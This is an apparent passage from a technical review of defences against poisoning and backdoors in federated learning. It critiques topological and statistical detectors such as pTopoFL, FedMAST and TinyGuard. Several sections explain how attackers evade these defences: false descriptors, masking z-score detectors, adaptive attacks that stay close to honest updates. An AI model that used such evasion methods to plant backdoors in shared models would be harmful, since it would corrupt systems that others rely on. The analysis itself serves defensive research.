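Rieck and colleagues found that neural persistence can show when to stop training. Training usually stops when the error on separate validation data no longer falls. They stopped when neural persistence no longer rose, which requires no validation data. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, this ended training half a pass through the data earlier on average and reduced accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points. They also found that the neural persistence of simple trained classifiers differed clearly from that of random weight matrices, while classifiers whose training had diverged looked similar to matrices of normally distributed random numbers. Neural persistence might therefore reveal strong noise from a server.

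### What shuffling the weights revealed

In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) showed mathematically that neural persistence depends mainly on the variance of the weights and on whether large weights are concentrated on particular neurons. To separate the two effects, they randomly shuffled the weights within each matrix, which destroys any concentration but leaves the variance unchanged.

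Shuffling the weights changed neural persistence considerably in single-layer classifiers, so the arrangement of the weights mattered. In networks with two to four layers, the arrangement usually mattered only in the layer connected to the input. Girrbach and colleagues ran 144 statistical tests on later layers, across three image datasets and many network sizes, and found no significant difference between original and shuffled weights in any of them. Most of the changes were smaller than 0.02, about as much as neural persistence varies when the same network is retrained from a different random start.

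In the later layers, neural persistence therefore roughly measures the variance of the weights. The spanning tree consists largely of each neuron's strongest connections, and if the large weights are spread throughout the layer, the strength of these connections depends mainly on how widely the weights vary.

Rieck and colleagues tried a simpler measure, a norm of all the weights, but it never gave a signal to stop training. They concluded that neural persistence captured something more. Girrbach and colleagues tried the variance instead, and it worked about as well. It stopped training two passes later on average than neural persistence did, with slightly higher accuracy.

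Their alternative, deep graph persistence, first standardises the weights in each layer to reduce the influence of variance. It then links each input to each output by the strongest path through the whole network, where a path is only as strong as its weakest connection. This measure no longer tracked the variance, but it was no better for deciding when to stop training. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that judging a model from its weights alone remains difficult. They had more success detecting corrupted images by combining the weights with the network's activations, but a server would need input data to compute the activations.

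### What this means for detecting attacks

These results suggest an explanation for any success in detecting server noise, although they do not directly refute Alipourjeddi and Miri, whose diagrams come from a different construction. Independent noise increases the variance of the weights, and it increases the distances between points in the row-based cloud for the same reason. The server could measure that variance directly, without computing a diagram. To show that topology adds something, an experiment would need attacks that leave the variance unchanged, or at least a comparison with a detector that uses only the variance.

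Neural persistence also has weaknesses as an attack detector. It uses absolute values, so reversing the sign of any weight has no effect on it, even if the attacker reverses only the incoming weights of one neuron. It also depends heavily on the largest weight in the network, because doubling that weight halves every other scaled weight. One unusual value could therefore cause an alarm or hide a change elsewhere.

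Weights can still contain evidence of a backdoor. In the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues report that classifiers using simple statistics of the weights, such as their mean, variance and norms, reached an AUC of 0.95 on question-answering models and 0.99 in one test on malware detectors, but only 0.75 on object detectors. These classifiers also had to be trained on labelled examples.

Another TrojAI experiment comes closer to putting all the weights on a line. The researchers flattened each model's weights into a list and trained a linear classifier on these lists, with the weights either in their original order or sorted within each layer. A sorted list contains all the information in an H0 diagram of the same values, because the gaps between consecutive values can be computed from it.

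| Models | Original positions (AUC) | Sorted values (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small image network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes, ResNet | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Street scenes, vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped with the first three sets, whose models all started from random weights. Neurons in such models have no common order, so a weight's position means little. The street-scene models came from a TrojAI round in which training typically started from pre-trained models. Their weights were already aligned, so sorting discarded useful information.

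A global model in federated learning is more like the street-scene models, because each round begins with the weights from the previous one. The server can subtract one round's model from the next, weight by weight, to see exactly where it changed. A diagram of weights on a line discards each weight's position in the model, which the server already has.

Reese and colleagues also found that backdoors become harder to detect from weights as models grow, probably because many subtle changes can add up to a strong backdoor. The bottleneck distance measures only the largest shift, so it is poorly suited to finding such changes.

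## Comparing topological descriptors that clients compute from their own data

In pTopoFL, published in March 2026, each client treats its records, such as patients, as points and sends the server a topological descriptor of 48 numbers. Vomo-Donfack and colleagues designed the method mainly to group clients with similar data and to reveal less about individual records. They also use it against poisoning, because they expect a malicious client's diagram to look unusual compared with the others.

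### From records to a trust weight

One round of pTopoFL works as follows:

1. Each client takes a random sample of up to 80 of its records and computes the H0 and H1 diagrams. The descriptor consists of 20 values of each Betti curve and four more numbers for each diagram: the entropy, the amplitude, the number of bars, and the number of bars longer than the median.
2. Each client trains the model on its data and sends it to the server along with the descriptor. The abstract states that clients transmit only the descriptor, but the server could not average models it never received.
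3. In the first round, the server rescales every descriptor to length 1 and groups the clients by average-linkage clustering, which repeatedly joins the two groups whose members are closest on average. It stops at a number of groups chosen in advance, which is two in the main experiments.
4. For each client k, the server computes δₖ, the mean distance from that client's descriptor to all the others. It converts this to a z-score, zₖ = (δₖ − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the δ values.
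5. The client's trust weight is tₖ = exp(−max(zₖ − 1, 0)). It is 1 for any z-score up to 1, 0.61 at 1.5 and 0.37 at 2.
6. Within each group, the server averages the models. A client's weight is proportional to its number of records, multiplied by tₖ and by exp(−d), where d is the distance from its descriptor to the centre of the group.
7. The model for each group is 70% the group's own average and 30% an average over all groups, in which each group counts in proportion to its number of clients.

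The server also flags a client as anomalous if its z-score exceeds a threshold of 2.0 in the main comparison, or 1.8 in the tests that vary the number of attackers.

Vomo-Donfack and colleagues describe the grouping as based on Wasserstein distances between diagrams, but their procedure uses Euclidean distances between descriptors, so the result depends on how the descriptor summarises a diagram. Some of the descriptor's entries depend mostly on sample size. Eighty distinct points always have 79 finite H0 bars, and if all the bars have different lengths, 39 are longer than the median. Every client with at least 80 records has the same values for these two entries. A hospital with 60 patients has 59 bars, with 29 above the median, and its H0 Betti curve starts 20 lower. Its descriptor can therefore look unusual just because the hospital is small.

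### The hospital test

The main experiment simulates eight hospitals that train a logistic regression on synthetic data to predict whether a patient will die within a year of a lung transplant. Each hospital has 60 to 250 patients with 20 features, ten of them informative, and mortality ranges from 10% to 45%. Two of the hospitals maliciously flip labels. A second experiment, the benchmark, has ten clients with very different class proportions and no attackers.

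The table gives the results after 15 rounds. For the hospitals, AUC measures how well the model ranks patients who died above those who survived.

| Method | Hospitals: AUC | Hospitals: accuracy | Benchmark: AUC | Benchmark: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pTopoFL | 0.841 | 0.786 | 0.910 | 0.791 |
| FedAvg | 0.790 | 0.792 | 0.897 | 0.856 |
| FedProx | 0.829 | 0.788 | 0.909 | 0.785 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.805 | 0.743 | 0.846 | 0.725 |
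| pFedMe | 0.821 | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.801 |

pTopoFL has the highest AUC in both experiments, although plain FedAvg is slightly more accurate on the hospitals and considerably more accurate on the benchmark. The other three methods are designed for non-IID data, not for malicious clients. FedProx, for instance, just penalises local models that move far from the global one, and it already achieves about three quarters of pTopoFL's AUC gain over FedAvg on the hospitals. The comparison includes no robust rule such as Krum or a coordinate-wise median, so it doesn't show whether pTopoFL is a good defence.

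Vomo-Donfack and colleagues write that pTopoFL detects the two poisoned hospitals and reduces their weight before they can corrupt the model. However, the paper and its appendices do not report how many attackers and how many honest hospitals the server flagged, or any client's z-score.

The pTopoFL experiments also included neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer. With the most uneven split of CIFAR-10, pTopoFL reached 74% accuracy, compared with 68% for FedAvg and 72% for pFedMe. On FEMNIST it reached 84%, compared with 79% for FedAvg. These experiments had no attackers, and the figures may not be final because the caption of the results table still includes the note "results to be completed".

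### The gain comes from the clustering

Vomo-Donfack and colleagues repeated the hospital test with parts of pTopoFL removed to find out which ones matter. Without blending between groups, the AUC fell only from 0.841 to 0.838. With all eight hospitals in one group, it fell to 0.790, the same as FedAvg.

The trust weights should matter most in this one-group version, because the attackers and all the honest hospitals share a single average. If the weights were still on, they did not change the AUC to three decimal places. The experiments do not test clustering without trust weights, so the improvement cannot be credited to the anomaly detector.

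Clustering alone could protect honest hospitals. Suppose the two attackers form their own group, which makes up a quarter of the average over all groups. That average is 30% of the model that the honest hospitals receive, so the attackers contribute 7.5% of the model. Under plain averaging with equal amounts of data, they would contribute 25%. Trust weights don't affect this reduction because they only divide the weight within a group, so lowering both attackers' trust equally changes nothing. Clustering may also have helped by giving hospitals with similar patients a shared model. Reporting which hospitals were grouped together, or repeating the test with random groups, would help separate these explanations.

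The gain depends on the clustering, so it matters whether the groups are stable. Vomo-Donfack and colleagues state a theorem that the groups stay the same if no descriptor moves by more than η and clients in different groups are more than 2η apart. They give no proof, and the condition isn't sufficient. Suppose three clients' descriptors differ in only one entry, with values 0, 1 and 2.01. Clustering them into two groups puts the first two clients together. If the middle value moves from 1 to 1.01, that client is now closer to the third and joins it instead. Here η is 0.01 and the original groups were 1.01 apart, far more than the 0.02 the theorem requires. A correct condition would also have to limit the distances within each group.

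### A limit on the z-score

A more basic problem with the z-score is that each attacker with an unusual descriptor raises the mean and standard deviation that the server uses to judge every client. When several clients are malicious, this limits how large their z-scores can get, however unusual their descriptors are.

Let ε be the fraction of clients that are malicious and a their average z-score. All the z-scores together average 0, so the honest clients' average is −εa/(1 − ε). The squares of all the z-scores average 1. Within any group, the average square is at least the square of the average, so

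1 ≥ ε · a² + (1 − ε) · (εa/(1 − ε))² = εa²/(1 − ε)

and therefore

a ≤ √((1 − ε)/ε)

With eight clients, this gives the limits below. The last two columns assume that all clients have equal amounts of data and belong to one group, that the attackers are equally extreme, and that only the trust weights differ.

| Attackers out of 8 | Highest possible average z | Trust each attacker keeps | Attackers' share without trust weights | Attackers' share with trust weights |
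|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.19 | 12.5% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.48 | 25% | 13.8% |
| 3 | 1.29 | 0.75 | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |

For example, suppose six honest descriptors are all 1 apart, the two malicious ones are 1 apart, and the distance between the groups is 5. The mean distances are 2.1 for the honest clients and 4.4 for the attackers, which gives the attackers a z-score of 1.73. If the distance between the groups increases to 50, the mean distances become 15 and 43, but the attackers' z-score is still 1.73, so each attacker keeps 48% of its trust in both cases. Real honest clients differ from one another, which increases the standard deviation and usually lets the attackers keep more trust.

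The hospital test had two attackers among eight clients and a flagging threshold at a z-score of 2.0. The attackers' average z-score was at most 1.73, so the server could have flagged at most one of them. It could still have reduced the trust weight of both, because trust begins to fall at a z-score of 1. If only flagged clients lost trust, at least one attacker would have kept full weight.

In a further test, Vomo-Donfack and colleagues increased the share of malicious clients from 0% to 50% and lowered the z-score threshold to 1.8. They write that the detector flags corrupted clients at attack rates up to 30%. But once more than about 24% of clients are malicious, the malicious clients' average z-score cannot reach 1.8, so the server can't flag them all. At 50%, pTopoFL's AUC was 0.771, the same as undefended FedAvg. This is consistent with the limit, because when half the clients are malicious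 and equally extreme, they all keep full trust.

The trust weights can protect an honest hospital even less when it is grouped with both attackers. If all members have equal amounts of data and each attacker has 48% trust, the attackers make up 49% of the group's average. After blending, they contribute about 40% of the model the honest hospital receives, compared with 25% under plain averaging.

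A server could avoid part of this problem by using the median and the typical deviation from it instead of the mean and standard deviation, because a minority of extreme values affects them much less. The method would still work only if unusual descriptors were a sign of poisoning.

### The theorem on adversarial influence

Vomo-Donfack and colleagues support their detector with a theorem, also without a printed proof. It assumes that every attacker's mean distance exceeds the honest average by at least a margin Δ. A parameter λ determines how quickly a client's weight falls with distance. The first part of the theorem states that

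attackers' share of the total weight ≤ εe^(−λΔ) / ((1 − ε) + εe^(−λΔ))

This is correct if each client's weight is proportional to exp(−λδₖ). According to the second part, the share is at most ε² whenever λΔ ≥ ln((1 − ε)/ε), which would reduce the influence of a quarter of the clients from 25% to at most 6.25%.

The second part does not follow. With ε = 0.25, its condition is met when λΔ = ln 3, or about 1.10. Each attacker then has a third of an honest client's weight, and the first formula gives a share of 10%. The attackers actually reach this share if all honest clients have the same mean distance and every attacker exceeds it by exactly Δ. To guarantee ε², the condition has to be

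λΔ ≥ ln((1 + ε)/ε)

which is ln 5, or about 1.61, in this example. The error is clearest when half the clients are malicious. The original condition is then λΔ ≥ 0, so it holds even if the attackers are barely distinguishable from honest clients. The theorem would limit them to 25% of the weight, although they would have almost 50%.

Correcting the condition would not make the theorem apply to pTopoFL, because the server uses different weights. The trust weight depends on the z-score, whose standard deviation grows with the margin. As the example with distances of 5 and 50 shows, two equally extreme attackers out of eight keep 48% of their trust at any margin, so their influence does not decay exponentially.

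The other factor in the server's formula, which depends on the distance to the group's centre, also has a lower bound. The descriptors have no negative entries, so after rescaling to length 1 they are at most √2 apart, and the factor is at least e^(−√2), or about 0.24. As in FedAvg, an attacker can overstate its number of records, and one with 48% trust could cancel the reduction by claiming about twice as many patients as it has.

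### Flipping labels does not move the points

Both the hospital test and the test with varying numbers of attackers use label flipping, and it is unclear how the descriptor could detect this. Each point represents a patient's features, such as age or blood pressure in a real hospital. Changing a recorded outcome from "survived" to "died" does not change those features, so the distances between patients stay the same, and so does the diagram.

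The appendix defining the descriptor does not mention labels, and the published code computes it from a single array of data points, with no input for labels. Including the label as an extra coordinate, 0 or 1, would barely help detect flipped labels. If a hospital flipped every label, patients who shared a label would still share one, so all distances would be unchanged. A partial flip changes the squared distance between two patients by at most 1. With 20 independent features, each scaled to a variance of 1, the average squared distance is 40, so a change of 1 would move a typical distance from about 6.3 to 6.4.

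The malicious hospitals' descriptors may still have stood out for other reasons. These hospitals may have had few patients or an unusual mortality rate, which could affect their descriptors because patients who die tend to have different features from those who survive. An honest hospital with the same features would have received the same descriptor. To check this, an experiment could flip labels at different hospitals in turn while keeping the features fixed. The z-scores should not change, apart from variation from the random choice of 80 patients.

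The code also returns 46 numbers, while the neural network that uses them expects 48, so the program cannot run as printed. All 23 entries for H1 are fixed at zero, with a comment that a real application should use other software. The H0 calculation is also wrong. When two pieces merge, the code chooses the survivor at random and records the death under that piece, so the next merge can overwrite it. Three points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line should have H0 deaths at 1 and 2, but half the time the code returns only the death at 2. The listing belongs to an extension for deep learning, so the hospital results may come from different code.

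Vomo-Donfack and colleagues expect model poisoning, like label flipping, to produce an unusual diagram, but neither attack has to change the features. A client can reverse the sign of its update without changing any of its data. Descriptors of the data could therefore only reveal attacks that alter the features, for instance by adding invented patients or putting a trigger into images. Even then, adding the same white square to many images moves them all in roughly the same way, so the distances among them change little. The main change would be in their distances to clean images.

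In the hospital test, the server already receives the trained models, which are better evidence of flipped labels than the descriptor. If a hospital flips every label, a fully trained logistic regression has exactly the opposite coefficients, at 180 degrees to those of the model trained on the correct labels. A simple angle test might well catch this. Flipping only some labels would change the model less, but it would not change the descriptor.

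### What noisy labels do to learned representations

Labels do affect the activations inside a trained network, and Sun, Mo and colleagues found a topological difference there in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (October 2026). They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 after giving random labels to 25% or 50% of the training images. About a tenth of these images kept the correct label by chance. They then took the activations just before the final layer for 300 images with correct labels and 300 with wrong ones, computed the H1 diagram of each group, and added up the lengths of the loops, leaving out any less than 1% as long as the longest.

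After ten passes through the training data, there was no detectable difference between the groups. After 50, the mislabelled images had 1.29 times the total persistence of the others at the lower noise setting and 1.37 times at the higher one. Their total persistence was higher in all eight training runs at each setting. The difference remained when H1 persistence was divided by H0 persistence, so larger activations alone do not explain it. At that point, the network gave the assigned wrong label for only 7% to 11% of the mislabelled images and still gave the correct one for 71% to 79%.

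This is good evidence that wrong labels change the shape of learned representations, but not that loops are needed to detect the change. Sun and colleagues also generated artificial points with the same average and pattern of spread as the activations in each class. The amount by which the real activations' persistence exceeded that of the artificial points did not differ detectably between the two groups, so ordinary differences in spread could explain the result.

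The average length of the activation vectors, a simpler measure than total persistence, was also better at estimating how many labels were wrong. Across five combinations of dataset and network, it explained 93.6% of the variation in noise level after ten passes, compared with 90.8% for total persistence. Excluding models trained on completely random labels lowered the figures to 89.2% and 72.9%. These figures come from the same models used for the calibration, so they don't show how well either measure would work on new ones.

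After ten passes, more label noise went with lower persistence in the image models but higher persistence in a model that classified news articles. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between noise and persistence weakened from −0.97 after ten passes to −0.23 after 50. A server would therefore need trial runs with known amounts of noise for its own model and stage of training. Sun and colleagues also compared groups of images they knew were labeled correctly or incorrectly, information that a server does not have.

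In their image experiments, Vomo-Donfack and colleagues compute descriptors from activations just before the final layer. But in their algorithm, each client computes its descriptor before training locally, and the server forms the groups in the first round. If the model starts from random weights, no labels have influenced the activations at that point. Descriptors computed after local training could respond to flipped labels, but a client usually makes only a few passes through its data per round, and the difference in Sun and colleagues' experiments took far longer to appear.

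### A client can report a false descriptor

Even a descriptor that changed when data was poisoned would work only if the attacker reported it honestly, because the server cannot recompute it without the client's records. An attacker can compute the descriptor from a clean copy of its data and train on the poisoned version. In the label-flipping attack, the attacker can report the correct descriptor without being detected, because flipping labels does not change it.

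One attacker can also send a false descriptor to protect another. Suppose seven clients' descriptors are all at a distance of 1 from each other, and the eighth, malicious client's descriptor is at a distance of 5 from each of them. The eighth client's z-score is 2.65, and it keeps only 19% of its trust. If one of the seven is a second attacker and instead sends an invented descriptor at a distance of 100 from everyone, the mean and standard deviation rise so much that the first attacker's z-score falls to −0.29 and its trust returns to 100%. The second attacker's trust drops to 19%.

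Statisticians call this effect masking. In an example from NIST, the US standards institute, a test designed for several outliers finds three, while a test that looks for one at a time stops immediately and finds none. A server could recalculate the z-scores after removing the most extreme client, as some other defences do, which would expose the first attacker in this example. Recalculating would not help against two attackers who both report ordinary descriptors.

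The same weakness affects other methods that depend on values reported by clients. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) has the server monitor each client's reported training loss, a measure of how badly the model fits the client's data. In its experiment, the malicious client was easy to identify because its false reports produced sudden spikes. This detector would miss a client that poisoned its update but reported a smoothly falling loss.

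Measurements of the submitted model are harder to fake without changing the model itself, which the server will average. *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (2026) compares how a client's model and the global model divide up the possible inputs, based on which neurons each input activates. Flipped labels can change this division because they change the trained weights. If the server calculates the comparison, the attacker can influence the result only by changing the submitted model. The server would then need suitable inputs, as it does for the neuron-based methods, whereas pTopoFL's descriptors require no data on the server.

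## Honest clients with unusual data and attackers who know the test

A server's own measurements are harder to falsify than a client's report, but the server can still flag an honest client with unusual data or miss an attacker who knows the test.

### Topology also varies between honest clients

*FedTopo* gives a small example with two honest clients that train on CIFAR-10 images. One client has cats and dogs, and the other has different cats and some ships. When both trained models process the same picture of a dog, their activations have different H0 and H1 diagrams.

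This method computes its diagrams from the many small grids of activations that a layer of an image classifier produces, not from point clouds. It raises a threshold, keeps the cells at or below it, and records when connected regions and holes appear and disappear. It then turns each grid's diagram into a persistence image and averages the images. During training, the method penalizes each client if its average differs from the one the previous global model gives for the same input. On CIFAR-10, with five clients, ten rounds, and only five of the ten classes per client, this raised accuracy from 66.7% under FedAvg to 77.9%.

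The server chooses the layer whose summaries best separate same-class image pairs from different-class pairs. This suits alignment, but a detector built on the same summaries would be sensitive to which classes a client holds. If each client averaged the summaries over its own data, a client with only ship images could stand out from clients with only cat images, even if they all used the same model.

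Variation also changes during training. When plotted, the five clients' features are far apart in the first round and almost coincide by the tenth. An alarm level that suits the later rounds would probably flag many honest clients in the early ones. The stability proof in *FedTopo* doesn't rule this out, because it covers changes to the input while the weights stay fixed, and different clients have different weights.

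Adding a training penalty to align the honest clients might reduce false alarms. But a malicious client could use the same penalty, so a normal-looking summary would not show that a client is honest. The main experiments include no attackers.

Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) found in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* that detection is much easier when honest participants have the same data. A customer rents several cloud servers and has them repeat the same short stretch of training from the same starting weights, so honest results differ only through randomness, such as the order of the examples. When half of the servers inserted backdoors, comparing the distances between the returned models identified 99.6% of them. A federated server can't repeat a client's training in this way because the client's data is private.

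### False alarms when attackers are rare

Even a fairly accurate detector can flag more honest clients than malicious ones. Suppose 5 of 100 clients are malicious, and the detector catches 90% of malicious clients and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average it flags 4.5 of the 5 attackers and 4.75 of the 95 honest clients, so fewer than half of its flags are correct. In general, if a share π of the clients is malicious, the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, then

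share of flags that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

| Malicious clients out of 100 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.95 | 15% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 49% |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| 40 | 36 | 3 | 92% |

Many experiments in this field make 20% to 40% of the clients malicious, so a larger share of flags is correct than would be in a federation with few attackers. With 5 attackers among 100 clients, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.5% for 90% of the flags to be correct.

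The harm from a false alarm depends on how the server responds. Leaving an honest client out of one round may do little harm. If the server permanently bans flagged clients and its errors are independent from round to round, a 5% false positive rate would exclude 64% of honest clients within 20 rounds. If the errors always fall on the same few clients, the other honest clients remain, but the model never learns from the excluded clients' data, which may be the unusual data the federation lacked.

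### TinyGuard's simple statistics

Much simpler measurements are an alternative to topological detectors. *TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and Aghapour, 2026) describes each update by a short list of statistics called a fingerprint. The fingerprint contains three measures of the update's size, each layer's share of the update's length, the mean, variance and skewness of its entries, the fraction of entries close to zero, and the share of the total size in the largest entries. The server takes the median of each statistic across clients and removes clients whose fingerprints are unusually far from these medians.

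The main tests used 50 clients. The malicious 20% sent noise, reversed or enlarged their updates, or flipped labels. On MNIST, TinyGuard's accuracy averaged 96.7% over the four attacks, compared with 75.8% for Krum and 95.9% for the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging. TinyGuard also slightly outperformed the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, but trailed it by 0.5 to 2.6 points in three tests with transformer models. The accuracy tables don't include undefended averaging, so they don't show how much the filter contributed.

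They also do not show how many attackers the server caught. Mahdavi and colleagues report a "detection precision" of about 0.80, which hardly changed with the number of clients or the alarm level, but they do not define it. In those tests, 80% of the clients were honest, so if the figure is the share of accepted updates that were honest, or the share of clients classified correctly, a server that accepted every update would also score 0.80.

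The features can also miss changes to an update. For example, reversing the sign of every entry changes only the mean and the skewness. The distance between fingerprints also combines the statistics without rescaling them. For an update with 220,000 entries, the sum of absolute values can be more than 400 times the update's Euclidean length, so this sum will often dominate the distance.

In the sensitivity tests, accuracy under reversed updates on MNIST with 50 clients was 67.8%, but the main results list 95.3% for the same attack, dataset and number of clients. Mahdavi and colleagues do not explain the difference. With a very uneven split of the data (α = 0.1), accuracy fell to 30.6%, which they attribute to the split and not to the defence. They did not test backdoors.

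### FedMAST's structural and spectral features

Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, tested a more elaborate defence, FedMAST, against backdoors. The server computes 22 features of each update, including its length, its direction relative to the other clients, how its size is spread over the layers, and the shape of its distribution of values. It uses them in three tests:

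1. It looks for features that are unusual compared with the other clients in the round.
2. It looks at four pairs of related features, because hiding an attack in one feature may make it visible in the other.
3. It compares the client's position in the round with a record of previously accepted updates.

A client that fails at least two of these tests is a candidate for rejection. Separately, the server tracks six spectral features, which describe whether a layer's change is concentrated in a few directions or spread over many. For each client, it keeps a running average of these changes with their signs, so a small but persistent drift adds up. If a round looks suspicious, the server uses the median of each weight instead of the average.

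The main experiments ran for 200 rounds, with ten of the 100 clients taking part in each. The clients had moderately non-IID CIFAR-10 data (α = 0.9), and the server started with a record of 50 rounds without attacks. For each attack, the table compares FedMAST with the best of the one or two other defences that Subramanian and colleagues tested.

| Attack | Attackers among 10 clients | Attack success, other defence | Attack success, FedMAST | Honest updates FedMAST rejected |
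|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain and scale | 1 | 85.7% (trimmed mean) | 2.6% | 16.3% |
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 94.4% (trimmed mean) | 1.1% | 10.4% |
| BC-Layers | 1 | 100.0% (Multi-Krum) | 1.0% | 15.4% |
| LGA | 3 | 94.7% (FLAME) | 1.6% | 23.8% |
| DBA | 4 | 89.5% (FLAME) | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| 3DFed | 3 | 85.3% (FLAME) | 1.2% | 9.8% |

FedMAST stopped all six backdoors and kept accuracy at 94% or higher. The results also support using several kinds of evidence. LGA makes each layer of a malicious update point in a similar direction to those of honest updates. The structural and historical tests each flagged at most 1.8% of LGA's updates, while the spectral test flagged 89%. Against 3DFed, the structural and historical tests flagged every malicious update and the spectral test flagged none.

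The drawback is a high rate of false alarms. At the detection and false-alarm rates for the constrain-and-scale attack, a round with one attacker and nine honest clients would average 0.97 correct rejections and 1.47 false ones. One likely cause is that the spectral test flags clients that exceed both the 85th percentile of all tracked clients and a fixed minimum. Without that minimum, it would flag about 15% of clients even if all of them were honest.

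The same clients also triggered false alarms repeatedly. Across the six experiments, the server rejected five clients' honest updates 69% of the time, compared with 13.5% overall. In a test with more uneven data (α = 0.3), it rejected five honest clients 83% of the time. Their mix of classes was no more uneven than other clients', so a client can look anomalous for reasons that don't show up in its label counts. Global accuracy barely changed, but an average over all test images can hide worse performance on the kinds of images those clients have.

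It is unclear how much of the protection comes from detection rather than from the median. The server uses the median in any round with even one spectral flag, and Subramanian and colleagues did not test the median alone. The attack-free record seems less essential. In a run that started without one, the server accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds and then rejected all 98 that followed.

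### No direct comparison with persistent homology

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare persistent homology with these simpler measurements on the same federated learning attacks. The experiments in TinyGuard and FedMAST do not include a topological method. Neither Alipourjeddi and Miri nor Vomo-Donfack and colleagues tested a simpler detector alongside their own.

*GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) offers the closest comparison between geometry and length in a federated setting. It uses intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions a set of points spreads over. In its simulation, one honest client and four malicious ones each sent a separate gradient for every example in a batch, which gave each client its own point cloud. Intrinsic dimension identified the malicious clients with more than 95% accuracy on street-number images,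 while the average length of the gradients often failed to separate them from the honest one. However, the attackers used images altered to fool a trained classifier, not poisoned updates, and the server had trusted gradients for reference. The server also could not compute a client's intrinsic dimension in ordinary federated learning, because each client sends only one combined update.

FedMAST would be a convenient starting point for a fair test of topological features. Researchers could add H0 and H1 descriptors to its 22 features, set both versions to the same false positive rate, and see whether the topological version catches more attackers. They could also test a version with only the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree to see whether loops improve detection.

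### Attackers who stay close to honest updates

The stability theorem implies that malicious updates that each lie within ε of an honest one can shift the Vietoris–Rips diagram by at most 2ε. Suppose the server raises an alarm when the diagram's bottleneck distance from a reference exceeds 0.5, and honest updates alone produce distances of up to 0.3. Attackers who stay within 0.1 of honest updates then never cause an alarm. In a round where the honest updates produce a distance of only 0.1, attackers can deviate by up to 0.2 without causing one. More varied client data forces the server to set a higher alarm level, which lets attackers deviate further in such rounds.

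The theorem doesn't establish whether such updates do any harm. An exact copy of an honest update has ε = 0 and adds nothing malicious. If 20 of 100 clients each submit an honest update shifted by 0.1 in the same direction, they shift the average by 0.02. Over 100 rounds this could add up to 2, but honest clients may undo part of the shift in every round.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues argue that attackers can resemble honest clients only by poisoning less data or using fewer malicious clients, which makes the backdoor's effect negligible. However, experiments with several distance-based defences show that harmful updates can be too close to honest ones to detect.

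Fenaux and colleagues tested seven defences against an attacker who knows the defence's rule, its settings and every honest update in the round. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. For five of the defences, the table gives the smallest number of malicious clients that broke each one.

| Defence | Malicious clients out of 20 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% |
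| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% |

With eight malicious clients, the backdoor worked at least 98% of the time against all seven defenses. One of them, Multi-Metrics, combines two kinds of distance with the angle between models, so using several measurements was not enough by itself to stop the attack.

A real attacker would rarely see every honest update before sending its own. Subramanian and colleagues assumed a less informed attacker, who knows which features FedMAST uses but not the server's thresholds or stored history, and who has to estimate what honest updates look like. They adapted an existing backdoor attack so that its updates would look normal on those features. Over the last 100 rounds, the attack succeeded 99% of the time against the direction-based defence AlignIns, 26% against FLAME and 0.95% against FedMAST, which rejected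 every malicious update. They leave two harder cases for future work, attackers who target the spectral history directly and attackers who return under new identities.

Mahdavi and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the fingerprint. As the attacker's update came closer to an honest fingerprint, it pointed less in the harmful direction, and the cosine between the update and that direction fell from 0.33 to 0.07. They tried only one search method and did not measure the damage to a trained model, so the experiment cannot establish their conclusion that being both stealthy and effective is "mathematically impossible". They also call a cosine of 0.07 comparable to random noise, but the typical value for random vectors with 220,000 entries is about 0.002.

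Very different updates can have the same fingerprint, because rearranging the entries within a layer changes none of the statistics. For example, (3, 1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1, 3) have the same fingerprint, although the angle between them is 123 degrees.

### A topology-inspired detector that attackers evaded

No topological detector of poisoned updates appears to have been evaluated against an attacker who knew the test. Alipourjeddi and Miri used random noise as the attack, and Vomo-Donfack and colleagues used flipped labels. The closest evidence comes from work on Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), a method that looks for triggered inputs to a finished model. In *TED-LaST*, Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) examine how TED fails and propose a repair.

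At each layer, TED ranks how close an input's activations are to those of examples from the class the model predicts. A normal input should stay near that class through most of the network, while a triggered input may start near its original class and move to the attacker's class in later layers. The ranks depend on which examples are neighbours. TED does not compute persistence diagrams or compare client updates.

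Attackers can blur this difference by training the model with weakened triggers and by giving some triggered examples their correct labels. In the experiments, triggered and clean inputs then overlapped in TED's features, so relying on neighbourhoods instead of raw distances did not make the original detector robust. The repaired version, which drew on knowledge of these attacks, makes more use of class labels and gives more weight to informative layers. Mo and colleagues report precision above 90% and an F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate, above 85% against every adaptive attack they tested.

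Persistent homology could have a similar weakness, because a malicious client could train its model towards a normal topological summary, as the honest clients in *FedTopo* do. In a realistic test, the attacker would know what the server treats as a point, how it measures distance, and which descriptor it uses. The test would measure how often the backdoor works and how many honest clients the server rejects.

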